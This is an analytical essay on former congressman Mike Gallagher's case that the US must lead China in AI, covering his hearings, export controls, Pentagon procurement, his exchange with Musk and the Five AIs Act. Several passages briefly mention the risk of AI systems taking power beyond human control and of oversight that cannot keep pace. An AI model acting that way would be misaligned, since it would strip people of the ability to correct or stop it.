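# Mike Gallagher on AI as a contest between the United States and China

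## Gallagher's career and his idea of a new cold war

Mike Gallagher is an American defense executive and former Republican congressman. He argues that the United States is in a new cold war with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), which has ruled China since 1949. He means a long struggle between two political systems that one side has to win. He usually names the party as the rival because he objects to the system of government and believes a growing number of Chinese people do too. He expects AI to be one of the technologies that help decide the struggle. He wants the United States to lead in AI, which means having the most capable systems and being the first to use them in the economy and the armed forces.

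Other people worry mainly about what AI itself might do. Their central fear is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and nobody can stop them. Some call for guardrails, the rules, tests and limits meant to keep AI safe while development continues. Others call for restraint, or deliberately slowing or halting development, alone or by agreement with other countries. Gallagher doubts that an agreement with Beijing would work because of his general view of how the CCP behaves.

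### From the Marines to Palantir

Gallagher joined the Marine Corps the day he graduated from college and spent seven years on active duty, mostly in counterintelligence and human intelligence, according to the 21st Century China Center's biography *Mike Gallagher*. He deployed to Iraq twice. On the second tour he took over from a team led by Matt Pottinger, who later became deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration. The two stayed close. Gallagher, by his own account a Middle East specialist, went to Pottinger to learn about Asia when he entered Congress.

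In between, he earned a doctorate at Georgetown University in 2015 with a dissertation on the Truman and Eisenhower administrations and the early Cold War. That work influenced how he argues, and he uses the planning papers of the 1940s and 1950s to show what a China strategy should look like.

Gallagher represented northeastern Wisconsin in the House from January 2017 to April 2024. In his last term he chaired two panels that bear on AI and China: the House Armed Services subcommittee on cyber, information technologies and innovation, and the new select committee on strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party. The House voted 365 to 65 to create the select committee on January 10, 2023 (Harris, 2023, *GOP pick to lead House China committee vows to win ‘new Cold War’*).

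The select committee could hold hearings and publish reports, but it had no clear authority to move legislation. Gallagher told Harris that it would be "an incubator or accelerator" for bills that other committees would carry, and that much of its work would be explaining to Americans why a place like Taiwan should matter to them. In December 2023 the committee issued about 150 recommendations for resetting economic relations with China. It is best known for the April 2024 law that required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the video app TikTok or lose the American market. Gallagher negotiated the bill with the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi. The committee continued after his chairmanship, as Gallagher had hoped. Since Democrats won the House in the 2026 elections, some of their members there have pressed party leaders to scrap it.

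After leaving Congress, Gallagher started in June 2024 at Palantir, a software company that sells to the US military. He runs its defense business, which includes finding contract opportunities and guiding research, according to Axios' *Palantir hires China hawk Mike Gallagher* (2024). In an interview quoted in Breaking Defense's *Palantir taps former GOP Rep. Mike Gallagher as new defense business head*, he described the move as a way to continue "the mission of defending the country, of preventing World War III". The job gives him a commercial stake in the military spending he recommends. He had recommended such spending for years before he joined, though news of the job was already circulating in March 2024, shortly before his main statement on China appeared. He is also a distinguished fellow at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington.

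### Why he thinks managing the rivalry will fail

Gallagher was promising to "win the new Cold War" when he took over the select committee. Pottinger and Gallagher (2024) made the full case in *No Substitute for Victory*, an April 2024 article in *Foreign Affairs*. Gallagher went over it again on May 16 in a public conversation, which the Hudson Institute published as *No Substitute for Victory* (2024).

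Pottinger and Gallagher start from the claim that the party "has no desire to coexist indefinitely" with strong countries that champion liberal ideas, because such countries are a constant threat to its hold on power. They rely heavily on the words of Xi Jinping, China's leader. In a text from 2014, Xi called for total victory in the contest of ideas with the West. In March 2023 he told Vladimir Putin, on camera, that the two of them were driving changes the world had not seen for a hundred years. Pottinger and Gallagher also cite China's conduct, above all the shipment of semiconductors, drones and gunpowder to Russia after it invaded Ukraine, despite a direct warning from President Biden.

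Hostile intentions alone would not rule out a managed rivalry, since hostile states often coexist for decades. Gallagher's case against one depends on what he calls the "Pottinger paradox", after testimony Pottinger gave at the select committee's first hearing, in February 2023. As Gallagher explained it at Hudson, the more one accommodates a Marxist-Leninist regime, the more aggressive it becomes, so candor and pressure are the better route to peace. If that is right, attempts to ease tensions make war more likely.

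The evidence for the paradox comes mostly from détente, the policy of easing tension with the Soviet Union that Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger pursued in the 1970s. Washington cut defense spending and said less about Soviet human rights abuses, assuming that Moscow would limit its own ambitions. Pottinger and Gallagher argue that Moscow used the time to expand its nuclear arsenal, sponsor Cuban troops in the Horn of Africa and finally invade Afghanistan. Ronald Reagan then set out to win. He dealt productively with Moscow later, after he had rebuilt American strength and Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power. Pottinger and Gallagher stress that order, but they say less about how much depended on Gorbachev, whom Washington did not choose and whom Xi has held up as a warning.

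In 2024 they criticized the Biden administration's policy of "managing competition" with Beijing. They credit Biden with strengthening alliances in Asia and expanding export controls, the US rules that limit sales of advanced chips and chip-making tools to China. But they say managing is a method, and an administration that treats it as the goal ends up valuing meetings for their own sake. Five cabinet-level officials visited China between May and August 2023. The administration listed the results as a promise to resume military talks, a dialogue on the responsible use of AI, and tentative help against the chemicals used to make fentanyl. They think this was too little. Gallagher added at Hudson that a government that cooperates on AI and climate while occasionally tightening export controls confuses its own agencies, which then lose the urgency they need.

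### What winning means, and where technology comes in

In the article's opening pages, winning means two things. China's rulers would give up trying to prevail over the United States and its friends in a hot or cold conflict, and Chinese people, from the elite down, would be moved to explore ways of governing without repression at home and hostility abroad. The authors put the goal more bluntly in the closing pages, as a China "free from communist dictatorship", with Taiwan as the example of what it could become. They say they do not mean forcible regime change, subversion or war. They want Washington to weaken the sources of the Communist Party's power and hold out for a leader it can deal with.

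*House China hawk lights a match on his way out the door*, a critique in Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine that opposes most US intervention abroad, complained that the article does not adequately describe winning. That seems too strong, because the article does describe winning as China's ruling party giving up hope of prevailing. But this is hard to use as a test, because it depends on what the party's leaders believe, and the article offers no date or measure by which an outsider could tell.

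At Hudson, Gallagher sorted the goals by time frame. The near-term goal is to prevent a war over Taiwan, and he thinks everyone in Washington agrees on it. The medium-term goal is to stop China from controlling "the commanding heights of critical technology". He saw agreement emerging on that, with room to argue about which technologies count. He found no consensus on the long-term goal. In the first Cold War, he said, planners chose their long-term goal early and worked back from it.

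The program is called "rearm, reduce, recruit". To rearm, Pottinger and Gallagher would raise defense spending from about 3 percent of GDP to 4 or even 5 percent, and add a fund of $20 billion a year for five years to deter an attack on Taiwan. To recruit, they would make trade deals with friendly countries, give visas to foreign engineers with skills the defense industry needs, and appeal to ordinary Americans, who they say can do their part by staying off TikTok.

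Technology falls mainly under the middle aim, reducing China's economic leverage. The authors warn that the United States could contain the Chinese military and still lose if Beijing held the West hostage through supply chains and its dominance of emerging technologies. So they want to end China's normal trade status and widen the limits on American investment in Chinese technology. They treat the chip controls as a model and want similar export bans for quantum computing and biotechnology.

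The article mentions AI only once, in the list of what diplomacy had yielded, which says that Beijing already uses the technology to spread fake images and propaganda. Gallagher's claims about AI therefore apply this strategy to a field that its main text hardly discusses, and they rest on the same assumptions about the CCP.

### The replies in Foreign Affairs

*What Does America Want From China?* (2024), in the July/August issue of *Foreign Affairs*, contains three replies to the article and its authors' answer. All three replies accept that the rivalry is serious. They disagree with the article about how pressure affects a government like China's, and the last also disputes its account of what Beijing wants.

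Rush Doshi, who had worked on China at Biden's National Security Council, held views closest to the authors' but was in some ways their harshest critic. He called their strategy a bad bet. He argued that openly seeking to end CCP rule would make the rivalry existential for China's leaders and give them little reason to hold back. The party's fall wouldn't guarantee a milder China either, Doshi wrote, since the end of communist Russia led in time to Putin's Russia. He also thought the authors had revived the engagement era's hope for a more liberal China, with toughness replacing trade as the means.

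The gap is much narrower on policy. Doshi listed tariffs, export controls, investment screening and wider military access in Asia as things the administration was already doing, and he praised the $20 billion fund as a new idea. He defended talking to Beijing while competing with it. He argued that explaining Washington's aims and their limits keeps a suspicious nuclear power from assuming the worst and reassures allies who would balk at a crusade.

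Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist and former State Department adviser, and James Steinberg, deputy secretary of state under Obama, went further in *The Perils of Estrangement*, arguing that outside pressure is as likely to entrench authoritarian rule as to weaken it, because it lets the party appeal to nationalism. They compared the program to "rollback", the 1950s idea of pushing communism out of places it already held, which they said took the superpowers to the edge of nuclear war. They wanted Washington to respond firmly to specific Chinese actions and keep working with Beijing on shared concerns, including destabilizing new technologies.

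They also cited a 2023 poll in which 87 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of Republicans wanted leaders to focus more on avoiding a military conflict than on preparing for one. The poll is weaker evidence than it looks because respondents had to choose between the two, and Pottinger and Gallagher would say that preparing for a conflict is how to avoid it.

Paul Heer, formerly the top US intelligence analyst for East Asia, rejected the diagnosis itself. He argued that Beijing pursues power and wealth ruthlessly but wants a stable world and knows it could not impose its system on everyone else. He suspected that Xi's remark to Putin had been garbled in translation from Chinese through Russian into English. He also cited the historian Niall Ferguson's view that détente worked and bought time for an overstretched United States. If Ferguson is right, the authors' main historical example does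 not support their argument.

### The authors' answer

Pottinger and Gallagher replied to Weiss and Steinberg that cold wars are dangerous but that the United States is already in one, which Xi is waging whether or not Americans accept the name. In response to Heer, they said they had checked the recording of Xi's remark to Putin and that the Mandarin meant what they had said it meant. That settles the translation problem, but not how much one remark on a doorstep can prove about a government's plans. For evidence of those plans, they rely on Xi's internal speeches.

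Their longest answer, to Doshi, restates the paradox. They quote Richard Pipes, a historian who served on Reagan's National Security Council staff. Pipes held that the Soviet regime would become less aggressive only if it failed and worried about its ability to govern, and that security and confidence would make it more aggressive. They conclude that the United States should do nothing to strengthen the CCP and should let communism, in Pipes's phrase, "subvert itself". They deny that this amounts to regime change.

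The exchange leaves a difficulty unresolved, because the same reply describes both a Chinese economy in crisis and Chinese conduct that is getting more dangerous. If weakness makes such regimes easier to live with, one would expect some sign of it by now. The authors can answer that they always predicted a rough first phase, as in Reagan's early years, and that Biden's diplomacy was relieving the pressure too soon. That may be right, but then Beijing's behavior over a few years, good or bad, doesn't count for much against the theory.

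Doshi had also stressed that China is far stronger industrially than the Soviet Union was and far more entangled with the world economy. The columnist Fareed Zakaria had similarly objected in May that containing China is too hard. The Washington Post's *The high cost of failing to contain China* (2024) answered that Zakaria had counted the risks of acting but left out the costs of failing to act. In response to Doshi, it cited the CIA's estimate that the Soviet economy was 57 percent the size of the American one in the 1970s, and current estimates of about 65 percent for China. The comparison is useful on size but doesn't cover trade, where the two cases differ most. The article acknowledges this difference, saying that cutting dependence on China will be much tougher and that failing to do so would cost far more.

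Some conservatives object that the country cannot afford the buildup. Gallagher, speaking at Hudson for himself and not for Pottinger, said he would choose "guns over butter" and reform entitlements, the large federal benefit programs, to help pay for it.

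## His case for American leadership in AI and for its military use

Gallagher set out the core of his case on July 18, 2023, when he opened the armed services technology subcommittee's hearing on AI and the battlefield. According to the official transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Man and Machine* (2024), he told the witnesses that looking into AI had convinced him only that if the CCP won the competition with the United States, or just the AI part of it, it "will likely use that technology for evil". Free countries, he said, "at least have the chance of using it for good", whereas the party would perfect a surveillance state at home and export the model around the world.

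### What the argument needs

Gallagher claimed only that Americans might use AI well, so examples of American misuse do little to weaken his argument. The argument does depend on the United States being meaningfully more likely than China to use AI well. It also assumes that the leading country can affect what its rival does with AI and can keep control of the technology itself, two premises he spent less time on.

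The claim about the CCP got most of the attention and is the best supported. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, a company that prepares data for AI systems, testified that China had built a facial recognition industry with government money and used it to suppress the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Eight days later, the House Select Committee on the CCP heard similar evidence at a hearing transcribed in *Commanding Heights* (2023). Lindsay Gorman, a technology researcher at the German Marshall Fund, agreed at the hearing that Chinese surveillance exports were propping up autocrats worldwide.

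But the same testimony makes it harder to see what American leadership would prevent. Wang said the original techniques came from the United States and China then raced ahead in using them. Krishnamoorthi showed the select committee a chart of the money Chinese AI companies raised between 2015 and 2022. Deals with at least one American investor accounted for 37 percent of that money. So American leadership in the research did not stop the CCP from building its surveillance state, and the CCP had some American help in building it.

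Gallagher argues that the United States has failed to protect its technological lead. He told the select committee that the country had won the first Cold War partly "by controlling cutting-edge technology". By the late 1980s the Soviets had more nuclear weapons and a larger army, but microchips, GPS and stealth had made American weapons smarter. Now, he said, the country pours research money into "a bucket with massive holes in the bottom", and the CCP obtains American technology through theft, forced transfers and front companies. He put the loss at $600 billion a year, the top of the $300 billion to $600 billion range that William Evanina, a former head of US counterintelligence, gave at the same hearing.

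American leadership could matter more in third countries, which can choose whose systems to buy. On July 18 Gallagher asked which "geopolitical swing states" the United States should cultivate to keep them from drifting toward the CCP. Wang named the United Arab Emirates and India, which were both developing large language models. Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, was more worried about the European Union, which he thought was deliberately cutting itself off from American technology.

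Gallagher closed the hearing by entering into the record an essay by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, which he called the optimistic case for AI. He read out its claim that "the single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance" and its proposal to adopt Reagan's strategy, "we win and they lose". The essay closely fits Gallagher's wider view of the new cold war, but it goes further than his opening statement did by ranking a Chinese victory above every other risk.

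### Machines and manpower

Gallagher began that opening statement with the Korean War, which he said he was obsessed with. He quoted the historian David Rees, who saw Western military thought as centered on the belief that "machines must be used to save its men's lives". Rees described Korea as a horrific example of a limited war in which one side had the firepower and the other the manpower.

Gallagher drew three possibilities from this. The first was that AI could make war more destructive, and the second was that it could make war less destructive, or at least keep American troops out of danger. The third was that the machines might "take power and go beyond our ability to control them", which he said had no parallel in the early Cold War.

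The Korean example supports the hopeful reading less than it might seem to. Gallagher noted that Koreans suffered even more from the war than Americans did, so machines that protect the side that owns them may not save lives overall. In a war with China, both sides would also have advanced machines. Wang testified that the Chinese military was investing in autonomous drone swarms and in radar systems that jam and blind American sensors.

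The best evidence that AI could protect soldiers concerned supply lines. Wang said that moving fuel and other supplies had been one of the largest causes of military casualties, and that self-driving vehicles, or convoys that follow a lead vehicle, could reduce those casualties. Kitchen thought the near-term danger also lay in logistics. When a member asked what worried the witnesses most, Kitchen said it was a more efficient enemy.

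The subcommittee spent much less time on loss of control. Ro Khanna, its senior Democrat, asked how far away human-level AI was, and Wang replied that such forecasts were often a way to distract from the current conversation. This leaves a gap in the case for AI leadership, because being first is worth much less if the winner can't control what it has built.

### The Pentagon's data and its slowness

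Most of Gallagher's questions about military AI concern how the Pentagon works. On July 18 he asked Wang why the Pentagon was wasting its data and had started no new flagship AI project since Maven, a program begun in 2017 that used AI to analyze drone footage.

Both complaints came from Wang's testimony. Wang said the US military generates more than 22 terabytes of data a day and that most of it goes to waste, because people overwrite the hard drives or leave them in closets. He said this happens because each office in the department handles data its own way, and because AI had only recently made the data so valuable. He didn't really answer the question about Maven.

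Wang also said that China was on track to spend about three times as much on AI as the US government that year. By his figures, the Chinese military put 1 to 2 percent of its budget into AI, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 percent for the Pentagon. These figures deserve some caution, since Scale sold data preparation to the Pentagon and Wang was recommending that the Pentagon prepare much more data. They also exclude private investment. Wang conceded that this was enormous in the United States, but said that commercial models had seen essentially no military data and would do poorly on military problems without it.

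Gallagher was less patient by March 22, 2024, when he questioned three Pentagon technology officials. The House Armed Services Committee had by then held nine hearings on getting the department to adopt new technology. In the committee's *The Technology and AI Fight for 21st-Century Operations* (2025), he said he saw no "adversary as formidable as the change-resistant culture in DOD". Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, gave the example that the military was throwing out data from many missions flown by its most expensive fighter jet because it lacked storage. Craig Martell, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, could not tell him when that would stop.

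Martell did describe some progress. His office had put software engineers in the same room as military users so that it could deliver changes within days, and it was completing many contracts with smaller companies in 30 to 60 days. He agreed that the department had to go faster.

Martell was also the witness who said most clearly when speed becomes dangerous. He said that checking the output of generative AI can take a lot of mental effort, and he saw strong demand for using it to let novices replace experts. He was happy with the technology where people could easily check the results and "very uncomfortable" where they could not. Gallagher's complaint about culture doesn't help much with that distinction, because an office that refuses a tool whose output it can't check can look the same from outside as one that is merely slow.

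Gallagher's remedy is to change whom the Pentagon buys from. He wanted it to make "big bets on a few companies that are non-primes", meaning firms outside the small group of traditional main contractors, and he wanted Congress to accept that some of the bets would fail. He described this in a conversation with Jake Auchincloss, a Democrat on the select committee, at an event held by a16z, the venture capital firm that Andreessen co-founded. Boyle (2024) published the transcript that March in *The China Threat*.

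He tied this to his near-term goal of preventing a war over Taiwan. If the United States neglected hard power, he said, it might "stumble into war on someone else's terms". He values military AI mainly as one way to deter Xi from starting that war.

Auchincloss agreed that the Pentagon should be a better customer, but he said 90 percent of the questions that matter in the competition are domestic, such as basic research, immigration, infrastructure and the falling math scores of American 15-year-olds.

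### Energy, talent and a narrow lead

After he joined Palantir, Gallagher moved somewhat toward that broader list. Axios' *Palantir defense head rejects complacency in AI race with China* reports that he warned against complacency in the AI race at a public event in November 2024. He suggested that the Pentagon could automate routine processes and spend the savings on more important capabilities. He also called AI innovation a "human problem" because it depends on attracting the best people, from home and abroad, into government and the companies that work with it. A month later, in Bloomberg's *Palantir’s Mike Gallagher Says Tech Startups Are Key to DoD Overhaul* (2024), he repeated his call for the Pentagon to change how it buys and said he was stepping up efforts to seed defense startups.

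Energy then became a larger part of Gallagher's case. AI data centers use a lot of electricity, so a country that can't supply it will struggle to build and run the best systems. In a June 2025 interview, Gallagher argued that AI leadership was impossible without a revival of nuclear power, according to a summary in TBPN Digest's *Palantir's Mike Gallagher on the nuclear OS deal, NATO strategy* (2025). He also feared that China would win over developing countries with civilian reactors, as the Chinese company Huawei had done with 5G networks.

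He has made similar points in several undated appearances on Fox channels. On *Varney & Co.* he warned that the United States risked losing "the AI cold war" and urged an all-out push on energy, defense and innovation, according to Fox. In another interview, summarized in the Hudson Institute's *The Role of Education in US-China AI Competition*, he called for changes to education and to policy on rare earths, the metals that many advanced electronics need. In a third, he called the American lead in AI "narrow", according to Hudson.

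The size of the lead depends on what one measures. At the July 2023 hearing, Wang said that the United States had clearly raced ahead in large language models, while Chinese companies and universities dominated international rankings in computer vision, the technology behind facial recognition.

The American lead in computing power looks wide. John Moolenaar, the Republican who now chairs the select committee, argued in December 2025 that China was still far behind by that measure, and he credited export controls (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar*, 2025).

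If the lead in AI models is as narrow as Gallagher says, that supports his complaints about the Pentagon, because a military that takes years to adopt a system will waste a short-lived advantage. But it also weakens his argument from unequal outcomes, since the CCP does not need the world's best model to watch its own citizens and would not have to wait long for one as good. For American leadership to limit what the party does with AI, the United States probably also has to keep a large advantage in computing power, which export controls are meant to protect.

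### Export controls and the Nvidia sales

Gallagher wants stricter controls that cover all of China. In July 2023 he praised the Biden administration for restricting advanced AI chips and for getting Japan and the Netherlands to join in, but he complained that China could still buy the next tier down. He also asked Evanina whether it was time to stop listing Chinese companies one by one, which he called "whack-a-mole", and to bar certain technologies from the whole country. The reasoning was that no Chinese company is truly private, so anything sold to one can reach the military. At the a16z event he said Washington should also close the loopholes in export licensing, which he blamed for Huawei's comeback in semiconductors, and cut off American investment in more sectors. Gorman supported controls but warned that restricting something China can already get around may open a gap in the market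 and encourage Chinese firms to leap ahead, as she thought was happening with lidar, the laser sensors that self-driving cars use.

The Trump administration has since loosened controls on some chips. In August 2025 it allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chip to China. Michael Sobolik, a colleague of Gallagher's at the Hudson Institute, said the decision had sabotaged the administration's own AI strategy. In January 2026 the administration formally approved sales of the more powerful H200. Pottinger told Congress that the administration was on the "wrong track", according to BusinessWorld's *Trump’s greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*, and Moolenaar (2025) had already written to the commerce secretary of his "serious concerns". Gallagher does not appear to have commented publicly on the sales, but everything he said about chips in Congress counts against them.

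The practical effect was still unclear in May. An opinion article in The Washington Times that month cited the commerce secretary's testimony that no H200 sales had gone through and that China's own policy was an obstacle. In June the administration tightened a different rule, blocking sales of restricted chips to Chinese companies outside mainland China. Moolenaar welcomed that change in *Moolenaar* (2026), from the House Select Committee on the CCP.

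### Oversight, and who profits

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, argues that military AI is already dangerous and that political and business leaders keep demanding more speed. It warns that relying on AI reduces people to data points on a screen and could desensitize soldiers to killing. Among the leaders it cites is Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, who has blamed regulation and bureaucracy for a loss of deterrence against China. Gallagher shares in the wider push for speed that the center criticizes, and critics fear it will lead the military to adopt systems faster than anyone can test or supervise them.

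Gallagher's witnesses in July 2023 had partly anticipated this. Wang wanted testing to become a standard part of every AI purchase. Haniyeh Mahmoudian, an AI ethicist at the software company DataRobot, argued that standard evaluations would speed up purchases because the military could reuse the same process for each new system. Kitchen agreed that guardrails matter but said the government should manage risks as it goes rather than try to solve them before it begins.

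But it isn't clear that the testing would keep up. When Matt Gaetz, a Florida Republican, asked Wang to help the subcommittee work out the core principles of such a testing regime, Wang's written answer was one sentence saying he looked forward to working on one. Martell's worries about unverifiable output came eight months later. Gallagher can fairly reply that moving slowly is also dangerous if it tempts Beijing to attack Taiwan, but that is an argument for paying for much more testing, and he has said far more about how slowly the Pentagon buys than about how much it can test.

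The other criticism is about money. *Palantir’s Latest Hire Is a Particularly Egregious Turn of the Revolving Door*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, accused Gallagher of cashing in on his government connections to win more public money for military technology firms. Palantir took in nearly $2 billion from the US government in 2025, much of it from the Pentagon, according to *Palantir Hires Former Democratic Senator and Braces for Political Backlash* (Yildirim, 2026). *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* (Wakeman, 2026) described a memo that ordered agencies to find uses for the company's software. Democrats are preparing to investigate Palantir's contracts when they take control of Congress in January. Gallagher also speaks about the company while holding his think tank post, as in an interview listed by the Hudson Institute on what Palantir could do for the Navy.

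The best reply is that he was making the same argument in July 2023, almost a year before he started the job. That is good evidence that Palantir didn't give him his views on China, military AI or the Pentagon's slowness. His statements from early 2024 are less useful as a defense, because at the a16z event he praised Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, just before calling for big bets on companies like Palantir, and news of his hiring was circulating by the time of the March hearing.

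The reply is also weaker for energy, which he did not raise at the July 2023 hearing on military AI. When he called for a nuclear revival in June 2025, Palantir had just signed a $100 million, five-year deal to supply software for building reactors. He may well be right that AI leadership needs more electricity, but a listener should know about the deal.

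## His doubts about a pause, a new regulator and an agreement with Beijing

On July 12, 2023, six days before the military AI hearing, Gallagher and Khanna spent about an hour talking with Elon Musk on Twitter's live audio service about whether anyone could pause AI, regulate it or reach an agreement on it with Beijing. Musk owned Twitter and ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. In March he had signed an open letter asking researchers to pause work on powerful language models. He had announced his own AI company, xAI, earlier on the day of the conversation.

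### The conversation with Musk

Musk said he would "press pause" on digital superintelligence if he could, but that this did not seem realistic, so he had decided to "grow an AI in a good way", according to NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, ‘Superintelligence,' and China*. He defined superintelligence as AI "smarter than any human at anything" and expected it within five or six years.

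Musk had already given up on a pause, so Gallagher didn't have to argue against one, and he doesn't do so in any of the news reports of the conversation. His remarks about China show his doubts. Musk's own behavior suggests a separate obstacle to a pause. He wanted AI development to stop, yet he had just founded a company to build it because he thought others would carry on regardless. American companies would put that pressure on each other even if China had no AI industry.

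Musk was more hopeful about Beijing. He had told senior officials on a visit in May that a superintelligence could take over from the CCP, and he thought the warning had registered because "no government wants to find itself unseated". He concluded that China was "on team humanity" and wanted to help write international rules. He also thought the biggest obstacle to regulation outside China was the fear that Beijing would stay out and gain an advantage, as Butts reported in *Elon Musk says China is ‘on team humanity’*.

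Gallagher had that fear. He was "very skeptical" that the Chinese Communist Party could be constructive in any international framework, NTD reported, and he asked Musk to name one where it had been. Musk is not reported to have named one. He replied that he was "kind of pro-China", admitted to having some vested interests in China and praised the Chinese people, whom Gallagher said he supported too.

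Gallagher's own example was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. The Washington Times (2023) quoted him as saying that American experts had spent a decade making the case for sharing it with China, and that the result was "total, pandemic-level disaster". His claim assumes that a laboratory leak caused the Covid-19 pandemic, which US intelligence agencies have disagreed about. The example also concerns sharing dangerous knowledge, so it is a better argument against joint AI research than against a safety agreement, which could just limit what each side builds.

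Gallagher had a stronger reply to Musk's point about superintelligence. He feared that even if Chinese leaders took the warning seriously, it would not be enough to slow their work, and he expected them to use AI in the near term for "total techno totalitarian control". That is plausible, since a government can worry about eventually losing power to a machine and still want better surveillance now.

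Still, Musk's argument assumes only that the CCP wants to stay in power, not that it is benevolent. The party's desire to stay in power is central to Gallagher's own account of it. Edgerton reported for Bloomberg that when Gallagher told Musk the party was on "Team Genocidal Communism", he cited the threat to Taiwan and the use of technology to control the Uyghurs. Those are good reasons to distrust the party, but they don't show that it would knowingly risk its own overthrow.

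The two men also ranked the dangers differently. Musk said that "nation-state battles will seem parochial ultimately compared to digital superintelligence". Gallagher felt sure of only one thing about AI, which was the contest with the CCP.

Wang agreed with Gallagher at the hearing six days later, saying it would be "a stretch" to put the two countries on the same team. But he expected Beijing to hold back large language models because they are so hard to censor, and he pointed to new Chinese rules requiring AI to follow socialist values. So the Communist Party was willing to burden Chinese companies when AI threatened its control of speech.

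Chinese companies remained competitive despite those rules. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from November 2026 in which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Gallagher's prediction that fear of superintelligence would not stop China from pressing ahead looks right so far. But nobody has tested whether Beijing would slow down under an agreement that also limited the United States.

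### A regulator that could keep up

Khanna agreed with Musk that the country needed a body to oversee AI. He suggested a commission of experts or an agency like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has to approve new medicines before companies can sell them. He thought this was necessary because Congress itself "lacks the knowledge" to weigh the benefits and dangers of advanced AI.

Gallagher thought such an agency would fall behind, according to NTD. He wanted "a more dynamic regulatory process", because even a sensible law passed that year "might be outdated very quickly". He said "the core dilemma" was finding a model that could adapt without stifling innovation.

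This objection is stronger against a detailed law than against an agency. Congress creates agencies partly so that specialists can revise rules without new legislation each time, and Khanna's point about ignorance in Congress was a reason to do that for AI. An agency modeled on the FDA would have a different drawback, because companies would have to wait for approval while foreign rivals might not. Gallagher may have had this in mind when he mentioned innovation. But in the remarks NTD quoted, he didn't explain who would update a dynamic set of rules, or whether anyone could use them to block a model.

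Musk was in less of a hurry than either congressman. He suggested that policymakers spend a few years learning about the technology before overseeing it, and he liked the idea of an industry body like the Motion Picture Association, which represents film studios. By his own forecast, those years would be much of the time left before superintelligence. Gallagher at least took the speed of change seriously when he worried about outdated rules.

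### Guardrails among allies

Gallagher has raised safety as well as competition. He and Khanna had both talked about balancing the benefits of AI against its dangers before they met Musk, according to The Hill's *Gallagher, Khanna to talk AI with Musk*. At the July 18 hearing, he named loss of control as a real possibility and used part of his first round of questions to ask about guardrails.

He told Wang that the average American understood the need to win the competition but worried about "uncontrolled AI", and that "everyone has seen Terminator". He then asked whether the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI could become the foundation for a "free-world framework for AI". The United States might first agree on common rules within the Five Eyes, its intelligence alliance with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, then do the same within NATO and gradually bring in more countries.

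Wang liked the idea but said the work now was to test every system against the principles. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, called the principles "40,000-foot guidelines". They require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Governability bears most directly on loss of control. Mahmoudian explained it as matching human oversight to the risk, so an AI system might recommend a movie by itself but should not make a lethal decision without a human.

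Such shared rules could prevent accidents in allied armed forces. They would do less about the companies that train the most capable models, and nothing about China, which would be outside the framework. At the same hearing, Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked whether countries should work toward a treaty. Mahmoudian agreed that they should think internationally but spoke only of working with allies.

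According to the House Armed Services Committee transcript, Gallagher did not return to loss of control in his later turns to speak. He did ask the witnesses how they would explain AI to his 96-year-old grandmother.

That November he and Khanna introduced the Five AIs Act, which took up the Five Eyes part of the idea. The bill, reproduced in AGORA's *H. R. 6425 (Five Eyes countries AI initiative)* (2023), would have required the defense secretary to set up a working group to coordinate military and intelligence AI across the five countries. The group would have compared the members' AI systems, tested ways to make them work together, and developed a shared strategy for research, testing and use. It would also have advised members on export controls and shared some of its results with other allies. It was to close in September 2028 unless the secretary extended it.

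Safety was a small part of the bill. The group would have tested the risks of running several AI systems together and measures to make that safer. Other duties were about speed, such as sharing the best ways to buy AI faster. Even under the ethics clause, the group was to "compare and use ethical frameworks to accelerate technological advancements". Nothing in the bill would have required a company or a government to delay a system. RNZ's *Proposed 'Five AIs Act' may fire up military intelligence cold war* (2023) described the bill to New Zealanders as a plan to join in on military AI "to beat out China".

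The bill had four Republican and four Democratic sponsors, according to LegiScan's *US HB6425* (2023), but it lapsed after the House sent it to committee. A Senate version from May 2024, listed in AGORA's *Five AIs Act 2024* (2024), also lapsed.

Gallagher said he wanted the free world to keep leading in AI innovation, "combined with sensible guardrails for AI use" (Office of Rep. Ro Khanna, *Khanna, Gallagher Introduce Five AIs Act to Advance Development of AI*, 2023).

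Someone who wants the United States to beat China in AI could reject guardrails altogether, accept guardrails that don't slow development, or accept restraint if China does too. Gallagher's statements support the second position. His question to Wang and his statement on the bill are hard to square with rejecting all guardrails. Much of his argument is about whether Beijing would cooperate, but doubting that China would keep an agreement doesn't commit him to slowing down if it did. In these exchanges, he named no inspection or Chinese concession that would change his mind.

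"Competition before safety" fairly describes his priorities, though he did not ignore the danger. He wanted rules that would not stifle innovation, and he proposed none that would hold back a system the United States could otherwise build.

### What he has said since 2024

Gallagher's later statements are mostly about speed, except for his and Pottinger's complaint that Biden's diplomacy, including the planned AI dialogue, had produced little. In an interview for Arm's *Tech Unheard Episode 2*, he said that software like Palantir's could let one person do in minutes what used to take hundreds of people thousands of hours. He meant this as an advantage in making decisions, and it may well be one. But it also leaves one person to check what hundreds used to, which makes the human oversight in the Pentagon's principles harder to provide.

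He does not appear to have said publicly whether he would support a pause today, or what he thinks of this year's proposals to limit or ban superintelligence, though he gives many interviews and may have addressed these questions somewhere. His answers from 2023 are a weak guide to his current views because the discussion has changed so much. At the July 2023 hearing, Kitchen and Mahmoudian called Musk's five-year forecast for human-level AI "aspirational". Three years later, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that their employers could be close to automating AI research and that progress might become too fast for anyone to control.

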